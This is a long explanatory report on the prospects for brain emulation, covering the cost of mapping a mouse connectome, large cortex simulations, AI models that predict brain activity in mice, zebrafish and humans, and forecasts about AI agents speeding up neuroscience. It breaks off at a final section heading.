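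Mouse neurons need far more correction than fly neurons because they are much larger. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, reports that a mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain but 10,000 times the volume, though Payne puts the volume ratio at 6,500. A mouse axon can run for many millimetres, and the software can lose track of it at any point.

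The largest mouse map so far comes from MICrONS, a $100 million American government project that began in 2016 and, as The New York Times (2025) reported, set out to scan one cubic millimetre, about a five-hundredth of the brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that the imaging alone ran nonstop for six months and that the team proofread only a subset of the neurons. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that tracing around 1,500 of them took over a million manual fixes, or nearly 700 per neuron, against about nine in FlyWire. If the new claim holds, the same $100 million would map 500 times as much tissue, though the MICrONS money also paid for recording the mouse's brain activity while it was alive.

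### Judging axons by their shape

PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025, goes after the proofreading. In the fly, people had to catch the errors that show only in a neuron's overall shape, and PATHFINDER automates some of that judgement. Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026), in *MoGen*, describe how it works:

1. A network segments the images cautiously, which leaves each neuron in many pieces but wrongly joins few of them.
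2. The system looks for possible ways to put neighbouring pieces together.
3. A classifier called SHAPE receives the surface of a candidate as a cloud of 8,192 points, taken from a sphere 10 micrometres in radius, and scores how plausible it is as a piece of a real neuron.
4. A search through the possible combinations picks the joins that give the most plausible axons.

The developers trained the classifier on mouse axons that people had already proofread. They used pieces of these axons as good examples. To make bad examples, they joined pieces of two different axons, imitating the mistake the classifier has to catch.

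PATHFINDER's developers report that, on a sample of mouse cortex, the software made about a tenth as many errors in axons as the best earlier system. Rieger and colleagues count about 0.79 remaining errors per millimetre of axon. That is very good for a single axon, but a cubic millimetre of cortex contains several kilometres of wiring. If it contains four kilometres, the software leaves more than 3 million errors in each cubic millimetre, or about 1.6 billion in a brain of 500 cubic millimetres.

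More training data would help, but each example needs a neuron that somebody has proofread. Rieger and colleagues tried supplementing these examples with synthetic ones from a generative model, MoGen, which turns a random cloud of points into the shape of a neuron fragment. Human experts could not tell its fragments from real ones. When they replaced a tenth of the classifier's bad examples with synthetic ones, the remaining errors fell by 4.4 per cent, to 0.76 per millimetre. A larger synthetic share worked less well. The team estimates that even this small gain would save up to 157 person-years on a whole mouse brain, several times what the recent insect maps took in total.

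### The proofreading bill

Asimov Press gives PATHFINDER's rate as about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹¹ cubic micrometres, so

5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours,

or about 3,700 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. At $30 an hour, the bill is $223 million, and at $50 it is $372 million. To fit the proofreading into $100 million, with nothing left over for microscopes, a laboratory would have to pay under $13.50 an hour. Finishing in five years would take about 740 full-time proofreaders, all starting on the first day.

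The calculation above treats the rate as the pace of a person correcting PATHFINDER's output, which is almost certainly right. Asimov Press writes as though the program itself did the proofreading at that speed, in which case applying a wage would make no sense. If a 4.4 per cent cut in errors saves 157 person-years, the whole job must take about 3,600, which nearly matches the calculation above. Because the two figures come from overlapping teams, the match confirms what the rate means but not that it is correct. PATHFINDER's developers also describe the gain as up to 84 times the proofreading throughput that earlier estimates assumed for a whole mouse brain. Dividing 67,200 by 84 gives 800 cubic micrometres an hour, close to the 760 that FlyWire's proofreaders managed when they spent 66,000 hours on a brain of about 0.05 cubic millimetres.

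People may not be able to keep up the new pace. Correcting 1.6 billion errors in 7.4 million hours allows 17 seconds for each, whereas FlyWire's proofreaders made about 20 edits an hour, or one every three minutes. Software that directs proofreaders to suspicious joins would speed this up a great deal, and many errors will be on twigs that are left unattached, as in the fly. But correcting every error at FlyWire's pace would cost about $2.4 billion at $30 an hour, which is well below Wellcome's range but far above $100 million.

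The calculation also applies a rate from axons in a sample of cortex to the whole brain, though wiring is packed differently in other regions. It leaves out checking dendrites, assigning synapses to neurons and identifying cell types, as well as imaging, computing and storage. Payne estimates that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost over $1 billion, so a $100 million project would have to compress its images as they came off the microscope and discard the originals.

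### Swelling the tissue and colouring the cells

Expansion microscopy makes imaging cheaper by letting laboratories use light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. Light microscopes normally blur together anything closer than about a quarter of a micrometre, so the laboratory first enlarges the tissue. It soaks the tissue in chemicals that form a gel, anchors the tissue's molecules to the gel and adds water. The gel swells and carries the molecules apart, roughly evenly in all directions, until a light microscope can distinguish details that it would otherwise blur.

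Asimov Press cites a twentyfold expansion of the tissue in each direction. This increases the volume 8,000 times, so a mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre would fill about four litres, and the microscopes have to image all of it. Even so, Payne expects light microscopes to match the resolution and speed of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025) describes a method that traces densely packed cells and their synapses in expanded tissue, which light microscopy could not do before.

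Light microscopy can also use colour, as E11 Bio's method, PRISM, does. Payne and colleagues designed 18 proteins that fill a neuron and that antibodies can tell apart. They put the gene for each protein into a virus and injected the mixture into a mouse's brain. Each neuron took up a random set of the viruses, usually between three and six, and made the corresponding proteins. The combination acts as a barcode, and 18 proteins allow 262,143 (2¹⁸ − 1) possible barcodes. The team then expanded slices of tissue fivefold and put them through seven rounds of staining, imaging and washing to identify the proteins in each cell.

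During segmentation, a trained network uses changes in barcode to find the borders between cells, even where the membrane is hard to see. The software then joins loose fragments whose barcodes match, including across gaps where a section is damaged or missing. In the pilot study, barcodes let the software trace a neuron eight times as far before making an error.

That result applies only to neurons the viruses had labelled, and a complete connectome requires labelling nearly all neurons. The pilot covered 10 million cubic micrometres of the hippocampus, one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain, and about 80 per cent of the cells there had a unique barcode. In a whole brain, 70 million neurons would have to share 262,143 barcodes, or nearly 270 neurons per barcode, though repeats do little harm if the cells are far apart. Payne planned to increase the volume mapped and the number of distinct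 barcodes tenfold every year. At that rate, the method would go from the pilot to a whole mouse brain around 2030.

### Who gets the credit for $100 million

The table below shows how the savings could add up. The second column of figures divides Wellcome's proofreading cost by 84, PATHFINDER's best reported gain. The third applies the savings that Payne hopes for in imaging (tenfold) and segmentation (ten- to a hundredfold). It also divides the proofreading cost by a further eight, which generously assumes that traces eight times as long need an eighth of the labour.

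| Step | Wellcome estimate | With PATHFINDER | With barcodes and light microscopes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $200–300 million | $20–30 million |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | $800 million | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $83–250 million | $10–31 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $1.1–1.35 billion | $38–141 million |

The cost could fall to $100 million, but only if nearly everything works. AI accounts for most of the savings. PATHFINDER removes about nine-tenths of the original cost, and the next largest saving, in segmentation, also comes from more efficient software. Chemistry and optics save only $180–270 million on imaging, but without that saving, imaging alone would cost two to three times the whole $100 million budget, no matter how good the software became.

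Barcodes are harder to credit to either AI or chemistry, because genetic engineering and antibodies supply the information and a trained network turns it into a tracing. Payne expected barcodes alone to address nearly all of the proofreading cost. If E11 Bio's method had matured before Google's, chemistry might now be getting the credit for reducing that cost.

A more serious problem is that the third column multiplies gains from two different kinds of microscopy. PATHFINDER's results come from electron microscope images, whereas expansion and barcodes need light microscopy. Payne and colleagues suggest that their method could be combined with PATHFINDER's way of judging shapes, but they have not shown that this works. The gains may also overlap, since both methods catch some of the same errors.

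Michał Januszewski, one of PATHFINDER's developers, sounds less confident than the price suggests. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) call reconstructing whole mammal brains "far out of reach" and say that human verification still takes the most time. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, are more hopeful and think that mouse connectomes could soon come within reach.

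In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected more than 716,000 proofreading decisions from maps of mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, and used them to train a single network to detect both false splits and false merges. If such networks work well on tissue they weren't trained on, they could reduce the labour of proofreading further. Brown and colleagues still describe proofreading as the rate-limiting step.

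The schedule is harder to cut than the cost. In Wellcome's 17-year plan, imaging alone takes five years, the time now claimed for the whole project. Even perfect software could only shorten the plan to five years, making it a little over three times faster. Only more or faster microscopes could shorten it further.

### A mouse cortex on a supercomputer

Simulation of the mouse brain has advanced even though the map of its wiring is incomplete. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, with about ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It divided each neuron into many compartments with separate voltages, so that a signal could fade or combine with others as it travelled along a dendrite. The fly model of 2024 had used a single voltage for each neuron.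 Fugaku took about 32 seconds to compute one second of brain activity, so simulating a day would take about a month.

The model's data came from two Allen Institute collections. One describes the shapes and electrical behaviour of sample neurons, and the other shows which regions of the mouse brain send axons to which others. Neither gives the connections between individual cells, because nobody has a connectome of the cortex. The team filled in the 26 billion synapses using general rules, so the model's wiring doesn't match that of any real mouse. The model also leaves out the roughly 60 million neurons outside the cortex.

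The team showed that a computer can run a model of this size and detail at a useful speed. They did not show that the simulated cortex processes a sight or a sound as a real one does, and the model had no body, so nobody could compare its behaviour with a mouse's. The fly model was far cruder, but it yielded 164 predictions that experimenters could check. The Fugaku model has no comparable record, so its extra detail is little evidence of its accuracy.

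A still larger simulation can contain even less measured detail about the brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. Asimov Press reports that it simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of normal speed, which works out to about ten hours of computing. The researchers extrapolated the model's wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

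Computing power is therefore not the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues find that models of mammal brains are limited more by computer memory and the links between processors than by the processors themselves. Both are engineering problems with known solutions, but missing measurements are harder to obtain.

### Recording lags behind mapping

The main conclusion of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* is that a lack of experimental data, rather than of hardware or algorithms, is holding emulation back. No laboratory has yet recorded activity across any animal's whole brain with every cell resolved. Zanichelli and colleagues' standard is to record more than 90 per cent of neurons at once, fast enough to detect single spikes, and no method meets it even in the worm.

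The largest recordings in the mouse cover about a million neurons in the cortex, or 1.4 per cent of the brain's neurons. They use calcium imaging, which follows a slow chemical trace of a neuron's activity and usually blurs individual spikes together. According to the summary, data collection has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, it would take another 26 years before recordings could cover the whole brain, which has 70 times as many neurons. The full report gives a faster rate, about a hundredfold since 2008 for the number of neurons multiplied by the sampling rate, which would reduce this to around 16 years. Neither extrapolation is reliable, because light scatters in tissue and electrodes displace the cells they record from. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells in larger brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future.

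Cheap connectomes would widen this gap. A laboratory might map all 70 million neurons but have recordings from only one in seventy. It would then have to infer what the other neurons do from their structure and molecules, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

Expansion microscopy may offer more here than cost savings. Payne and colleagues stained five synaptic proteins along with the barcodes, which let them tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. They detected about nine million synapses in the pilot volume. Further rounds of staining could show ion channels or receptors, which affect how strongly a synapse acts. Software could not have extracted this information from the older images because it comes from the chemical staining.

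The summary recommends starting with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish. It estimates that emulations of these animals could arrive within the decade, at a project cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It lists a first mouse connectome among projects costing upwards of $100 million and a mouse emulation among those costing upwards of $1 billion. Emulating a fly might therefore cost more than mapping a mouse brain, which suggests that much of the work of emulation lies outside mapping. Starting with small animals would partly be a way to learn how much a model improves with more data. Until researchers know that, they can't say how much they would have to measure to emulate a mouse.

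A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and about 3,000 times the volume. If the $100 million price held, a human connectome would cost $300 billion if costs rose with volume, or $120 billion if they rose with the number of neurons. Yet the summary gives a starting cost of about $10 billion for a human emulation effort, which makes sense only if the price per neuron falls by another factor of ten or more. Recording every neuron in a living person's brain is not possible with present methods. It would also be unethical, since the best methods require opening the skull and altering the neurons' genes.

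### Dates for a human emulation

Forecasts of when a human brain could be emulated differ by about a century. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that computers would continue to improve. They thought emulation should be possible before the middle of this century if a model of each neuron's electrical behaviour was detailed enough, and later if the model had to include the chemistry inside each cell.

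An Asimov Press essay predicts that the first human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades, and that its readers may live to see it. That depends on further technical breakthroughs and on turning a scattered academic field into something like an industry. The essay's requirements go beyond the roadmap's minimum to include hormones, some cells other than neurons, and connections that change with experience. It acknowledges that no existing model has all of these. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* is vaguer, foreseeing an international coalition on the scale of CERN "in about a decade or more", which would only begin the effort.

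Neuroscientists without a stake in emulation seem to expect a much longer wait. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them for a 2025 paper, and the median respondent expected a mouse emulation around 2065 and a human one around 2125. They were not asked to assume that AI would transform research, and many probably assumed that it would not. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the analysis within a few years should choose an earlier date, though that does not settle whether emulation would come before superintelligence.

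The cost of the map explains little of this disagreement. A forecaster who accepted the $100 million price would still have to decide how much biology a model needs and how to measure it in a living brain. Although the worm was mapped long ago, the survey's respondents expected its first emulation only around 2045.

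## AI models that predict brain activity

A laboratory can also train a model of a brain, called a digital twin, on recordings of how the brain responds to films, without mapping its wiring. One such model predicts the activity of thousands of individual neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, and another predicts the brain scans of people watching television. In November 2026 Stanford University announced that it would spend five years collecting scans for a larger model. Predicting a brain's activity is a more modest aim than emulating the brain, and neuroscientists disagree about how much prediction helps with emulation.

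### Training on a mouse's visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice by calcium imaging, through a window in the skull. Each mouse could run on a treadmill but not turn its head, while a monitor played natural videos. The network receives the video, the position of the mouse's eye, the size of its pupil and its running speed. It has four parts:

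1. The perspective module uses the eye position to work out which part of the screen falls where on the retina.
2. The modulation module turns running speed and pupil size into a summary of how aroused the mouse is.
3. The core, which does most of the work, combines the two and describes every location in the visual field with 512 numbers, or features.
4. The readout gives each neuron one location and 512 weights of its own. It multiplies the features at that location by the weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a predicted level of activity.

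Training adjusts all four parts to reduce the loss, a measure of error:

loss = sum of (*r* − *y* log *r*),

where *y* is a neuron's recorded activity at one moment and *r* is the prediction. Each term is smallest when *r* equals *y*. Predicting 1 when the neuron fired 2 spikes costs about seven times as much as predicting 9 when it fired 10. That suits neurons, whose activity varies more when they fire a lot. Wang and colleagues also tried the more common squared error, and their models predicted markedly worse.

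One session yields only about an hour of data, because the mouse loses attention and the equipment becomes less stable. The team therefore pooled more than 900 minutes of recordings from around 66,000 neurons in eight mice, and trained a single core on all of them. For a new mouse, they froze this core and fitted only the other three parts. They then tested the model on new videos and on types of stimuli not used in training, including still images, moving stripes and flashing dots.

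### A score corrected for noise

A neuron never responds in exactly the same way twice, so even a perfect model could not match every recording. The usual score allows for this. It takes the correlation between the prediction and the average recorded response, and divides it by the highest correlation that the noise permits:

CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

CC_max = √[(*N* × Var(*m*) − *V*) / ((*N* − 1) × Var(*m*))]

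Here *N* is the number of times the mouse saw the clip, *m* is the response averaged over those showings, and *V* is the average variance of a single showing. Suppose a mouse sees a clip twice and a laboratory measures one neuron at four moments:

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First showing | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Second showing | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Average (*m*) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
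| Model's prediction | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The average response has a variance of 4, the prediction has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 2. The plain correlation is therefore 2/√(2 × 4), or 0.71. The response to each single showing has a variance of 5, so the ceiling is √[(2 × 4 − 5)/(1 × 4)], or 0.87. Dividing the plain correlation by the ceiling gives a corrected score of 0.82.

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model that predicted twice the right activity throughout would score the same as one that predicted the right amount. The noise correction also treats anything that differs between showings of the film as noise, including changes in the animal's mood or whatever the film happens to remind it of. That is reasonable for a study of vision, but an emulation would have to reproduce those things too, and the score doesn't measure them.

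### New films, new mice and some anatomy

The new network scored 25 to 46 per cent higher than the best earlier model when both were trained on the same data, but Wang and colleagues credit most of their progress to having much more data. The shared core also reduced the recording time needed for a new mouse. Models using it for four new mice reached a median score above 0.65 on natural videos with less than half an hour of recordings, while models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. On the moving stripes, which no part of the model had trained on, the models with the shared core scored above 0.55 with 16 minutes of video recordings, while those trained from scratch needed over an hour.

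A score of 0.65 means that, for the median neuron, the model accounts for at most about 42 per cent (0.65 squared) of the variation that repeats from one showing to the next. The model does better on some classic measurements. Many visual neurons respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle, and for the most sharply tuned 11 per cent, the model's predicted angle was typically within 4 degrees of the one measured in the animal.

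The team also modelled the MICrONS mouse. Before slicing its tissue, researchers had recorded more than 70,000 of its neurons, but for only about 42 minutes per session. With the shared core, median scores rose from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. Although the mouse is dead, anyone with the model can still predict how its neurons would have responded to new films. Andreas Tolias, the study's senior author, told Stanford Medicine (2025) that an accurate model lets researchers run many more experiments and then test the most promising ones in a real brain.

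More surprisingly, the model's weights contained information about anatomy, although it was not trained on anatomical data. Using a neuron's 512 weights, a simple classifier identified which of four visual areas the neuron belonged to with 68 per cent accuracy, against 25 per cent by chance. For 11 cell types, which anatomists had defined by shape, its accuracy was 32 per cent, against 9 per cent by chance. Cell types lie at different depths, and recordings are noisier deeper down, so the classifier might have been detecting depth. Wang and colleagues found that the weights improved the predictions even when the classifier was also given the depth. In related studies, the weights helped to predict which neurons form synapses with each other, beyond what their closeness would explain. How a neuron responds is clearly connected to how it is built, but the classifier misidentifies far too many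 cell types to replace microscopy.

### Forecasting a whole fish brain

The mouse model receives the film as it plays. Forecasting is harder because the model has to predict what a brain will do next from what it has just done. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) tests forecasting on recordings from a six-day-old zebrafish larva, which is transparent enough for a microscope to image its whole brain. The researchers recorded 71,721 neurons for two hours while showing the fish nine kinds of visual scene. The microscope took about 0.9 seconds to image the whole brain each time, which is far too slow to show single spikes.

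A model receives either the last 4 pictures or the last 256 (almost four minutes) and forecasts the next 32 (about half a minute). The score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between forecast and recorded activity, so lower is better. Lueckmann and colleagues compared the models with two methods that need no training. One forecasts each neuron's recent average, and the other forecasts its average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the scene.

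The models mostly beat both baselines. But when they had only four frames of input and had to forecast the full half-minute, 53 of 120 runs beat the lookup of earlier responses. On a type of scene left out of training, a model that worked directly on the video of the brain had an advantage when predicting one frame ahead, but not further ahead.

Given the longer stretch of activity, a simple network that forecast each neuron from its own past did about as well as more complex networks that could combine information across neurons. Neurons drive each other, so a good model of the mechanism should forecast better when it uses other neurons' activity. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that current methods waste this information. Nobody knows how much forecasts could improve, because an unknown share of the brain's activity is random.

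### From television to brain scans

Models of the human brain mostly rely on functional MRI (fMRI), which needs no surgery. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which peak about five seconds after nearby neurons respond. It records one value for each small block of tissue, called a voxel.

Meta published TRIBE v2 in May 2026. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a step towards experiments on a computer. Three existing AI models convert a film's pictures, sound and dialogue into numbers. Another network combines these numbers over a 100-second window, and a final layer, fitted to each person, predicts activity at 20,484 points on the cortex and 8,802 voxels deeper in the brain. Training minimises the squared error between predicted and measured activity. The full dataset contains over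 1,100 hours of fMRI from 720 people, but TRIBE v2 was trained on only 25 of them and tested on the other 695. The 25 spent about 450 hours in the scanner in total, and four of them watched six seasons of *Friends*.

On the best test recordings, the model's predictions correlated with the group's average response at close to 0.4. This was twice the correlation for the median participant's own scan, which is noisy. The 0.4 is not corrected for noise, so it can't be compared with the mouse model's 0.65. After being adapted with up to an hour of scans from a new person, the model did two to four times as well as a simpler one trained on that person alone. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the team doubled the data.

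TRIBE v2 also reproduced some textbook findings. Given pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words, it predicted responses in the regions that specialise in each. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, tested it on other textbook experiments, with mixed results. In a real brain, the left half of the visual field activates the right side of the visual cortex, and vice versa, but the model predicted no such difference. D'Ascoli and colleagues had expected such a weakness, because they saved memory by averaging the video features over the whole picture, which discarded information about position. The averaging cannot explain why the model also lacked the orderly map of tones found in the human auditory cortex. The model did better with moving dots. Of the 1 per cent of points with the strongest predicted response to motion,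 22 per cent fell in the known motion area, which covers only 0.42 per cent of the cortex.

Strawa's preprint has only one author, but in tests his method distinguished artificial models that had such maps from models that didn't. The mouse model, by contrast, has a readout that gives each neuron a location in the visual field, and after training those locations reproduced the map in the real mouse's cortex. The parts of the brain's organisation that a model recovers seem to depend a good deal on what its designers built in.

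Later in the year, an international team fitted simulations of 90 connected brain regions to the resting scans of 6,986 people, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*. Adjusting the simulation to each person improved its match with the scans by an average of 12 per cent. Each simulation contains populations of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, so its settings have a biological meaning. The settings that govern excitability had an average correlation of 0.27 with the amount of grey matter. But as with other fitted models, several combinations of settings may produce the same scan.

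The next model of human brain activity should have far more training data. The Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). It will use a powerful fMRI scanner and magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons and tracks activity much faster than fMRI but locates it less precisely. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. Each person would contribute about 140 hours, twice as much as each *Friends* viewer, and the total would be about 31 times TRIBE v2's training data. That is about five doublings, so accuracy would rise by about five more steps if each doubling keeps adding the same amount. Better AI will do little to shorten the five years of data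 collection, which is far longer than the two days of computing used for TRIBE v2.

### Sixty thousand neurons to a voxel

Scanning for more hours does not increase the resolution of fMRI. In the MICrONS mouse, one cubic millimetre of cortex contained about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses. An fMRI voxel of that size would give a single number for all of them. Each neuron has about a thousand opportunities to fire in the second or so between readings, so that number summarises some 60 million possible spikes. A huge number of different firing patterns would produce the same voxel value, so the value cannot show which neurons fired or which synapses carried the signal, and an emulation requires this information.

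TRIBE v2 is even coarser. The human cortex has around 16 billion neurons, or about 780,000 for each point on the cortical surface where the model predicts activity. For deeper regions, the model uses voxels 2 millimetres across, each with eight times the volume of the MICrONS sample. In total, it has 29,286 outputs for a human brain, about a fifth of the number of neurons in a fruit fly's brain.

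Measurement is again the main obstacle. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a compromise proposed in a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick. Electron microscopy would supply full detail for small samples of tissue, statistics from those samples would fill in the rest, and MRI would adapt the result to the individual. Such a model might be very useful in medicine, but most of its synapses would be typical ones rather than the person's own. If memories are stored in synapses, the model would lack the person's memories.

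### Whether prediction explains anything

Teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that more data will keep improving these models, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). In *The Journal of Neuroscience* that November, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton, whose team had built the "digital sphinx", and Patrick Mineault debated whether a model that predicts brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether such an explanation requires a model of the body.

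The mouse model offers some evidence that models that predict brain activity can also help explain it. Neuroscientists already knew that similar neurons tend to connect. SynBioBeta's *Digital Twins of Mouse Brains Could Rewrite Neuroscience* reports that Tolias's group used the model to find that preferring the same kind of stimulus matters more for connection than responding to the same part of the visual field. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* uses a method called an inception loop, in which researchers train a model on a mouse's responses, use it to design new images, and show these to the same neurons to test the model's predictions. This let them measure a neuron's invariance, meaning how much an image can change without changing the response. In the MICrONS mouse, neurons receiving a connection tended to be more invariant than the neurons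 sending it. This finding about how the cortex builds up its picture of the world required the wiring map as well as the model.

The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues that pooling data from many animals works because neurons act in collective patterns that are largely the same across individuals, so a network can learn them from many brains at once. On this view, a model's success is itself a discovery, even before anyone has worked out what the patterns are.

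*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, published in The Transmitter, suggests that AI now offers neuroscience prediction without understanding, much as epicycles did for astronomy. For a thousand years, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets using epicycles, circles turning upon circles around a stationary Earth. They could predict where Mars would appear next month without knowing what kept it moving. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, an essay in The Transmitter about language models that resemble the brain, argues that a high prediction score rarely explains the resemblance, and that researchers have to alter a model's internal mechanisms and test what follows.

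By that standard, the current models are weak. In the mouse model, every recorded neuron is an output and sends nothing to the others, so deleting one leaves the predictions for the rest unchanged. The crude fly simulation of 2024 did better because its neurons were connected and experimenters could silence the same neurons in the model and in the insect. Prediction can lead to explanation when researchers use it to choose experiments, as in the inception loops, but a rising prediction score is not evidence that a model uses the same mechanism as the brain.

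### Whether the model needs a body

Data on the body added little to predictions of activity in the mouse's visual cortex. When Wang and colleagues removed the module that tracks the eye from their model, accuracy fell by 2.3 per cent, and without the one for running and pupil size it fell by 2.8 per cent. These results support only limited conclusions, because the mice had their heads fixed and were only watching. D'Ascoli and colleagues consider it a fundamental limitation of their own model that it treats the brain as a passive observer.

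Outside the laboratory, an animal's movements determine what it sees next. The zebrafish experiment included a simple version of this. The larva's head stayed still, but electrodes picked up the swimming signals in its tail, and the scene below it moved accordingly. When the team changed how far the scene moved for a given effort, the fish learned to swim harder or more gently. A model meant to run by itself, rather than only predict responses to scenes it is given, has to produce the swimming and calculate what the fish would see as a result. Small errors in the movement would change the model's input and affect everything that followed.

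Emulation therefore requires some kind of body, and Asimov Press describes the goal as a brain in a virtual body that behaves indistinguishably from the original. But the digital sphinx shows that lifelike movement doesn't prove the brain model is right.

### Enough for an implant, too little for an emulation

Advocates of enhancement could often accept the sceptical answer. A decoder in a speech implant does a related task in the opposite direction, turning brain activity into speech, and it only has to be accurate to be useful. Its wearer can notice mistakes and try again, and already has a body, so developers don't need to simulate one.

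Devices that write signals into the brain need more than a model trained on people watching films. Such a model's training data include no electrical pulses from an implant, so there is little reason to trust its predictions of their effects. Developers could record responses to many such pulses and train on those, but the model would still only predict the responses, not explain them. Raising a capacity above its healthy level is harder still, because it means putting the brain into states that nobody has recorded. For that, an explanation of why the brain responds as it does would be much more useful than a model that closely fits ordinary brains.

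The sceptical answer would be much worse for emulation. A model whose neurons don't affect each other cannot be an emulation, however well it predicts, and more hours of fMRI will not change that. Predictive models could still help indirectly. Wang and colleagues inferred structure from activity, whereas someone building an emulation from a wiring map has the structure and needs to infer the activity. If the link between the two is strong enough to use in that direction, a map plus recordings from some neurons might be enough to infer what the rest do.

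Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Whole-Brain Models*, point out that detailed simulations of the cortex reproduce its activity but cannot perform tasks, while networks that predict brain activity well are not built like a brain. They propose combining the two approaches in models that take their connections from real anatomy, sustain their own activity without a stimulus, perform many tasks, and produce signals that can be checked against brain recordings. These models would represent the anatomy of regions and cell populations, so even a completely successful one would not copy a particular brain.

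The larval zebrafish may provide the first evidence on whether knowing the wiring improves predictions of activity across a whole vertebrate brain. After recording a fish's brain activity, the ZAPBench team imaged the same fish with an electron microscope, and specialists have been proofreading its connectome. Once they finish, modellers can add the real connections to their forecasting models and see how much the error falls. A sharp fall would mean that the connectome contains much of the information the forecasts lack. If the error barely changes, either the models still cannot use the connections or the missing information lies outside the wiring, as it seems to in the worm.

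## AI agents as neuroscience researchers

Segmentation software and digital twins speed up single tasks, but researchers still choose the question, do the experiment and interpret the result. An AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it write and run code, look at the output and decide what to do next for hours or days at a time, could take over more of this work. If agents could do everything a neuroscientist does, they would speed up every task, including whichever one was holding the field back. In tests on real data, the best agents are now very good at carrying out a specified analysis but less reliable at judging what the results mean. These tests leave out the slow work of getting data from living brains.

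### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used to build probes for studying small groups of neurons. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and he applied the same forecast to neuroscience. That period would begin when what he calls powerful AI arrives, which he thought might be as early as 2026. He described powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He imagined it as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs the robots or people who run them, and invents new methods, rather than as a better tool for analysing data.

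The forecast depends mostly on those new methods. Amodei estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. His examples from neuroscience include optogenetics and expansion microscopy. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often, because the same few people keep making them, often on small budgets and years later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

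CRISPR is a good example of a missed opportunity, but he picked it knowing how it turned out. A cleverer researcher in the 1980s would have had many other odd findings to follow up, and would have needed lab experiments to learn which ones led anywhere.

The essay lists five limits on what intelligence can do. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More intelligence doesn't help when the data don't exist. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict. Laws, ethics and habits restrict what researchers may do to people, and physical laws restrict everything. Because of these limits, Amodei expects a tenfold acceleration and is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one. He also thinks uploading a mind probably falls outside the 5 to 10 years, even with powerful AI. So the most optimistic well-known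 forecast supports cures for mental illness and probably some improvement in healthy people's cognition, but not an early emulation.

Some readers thought the forecast was too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion, one of them objected that AI progress need not stop at the level of the best humans, so the systems could be radically smarter as well as faster and more numerous. In a footnote to the essay, Amodei says that AI will keep improving but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit its effect. Who is right depends on how neuroscientists' time is divided between thinking and waiting.

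### Picking the real abstract

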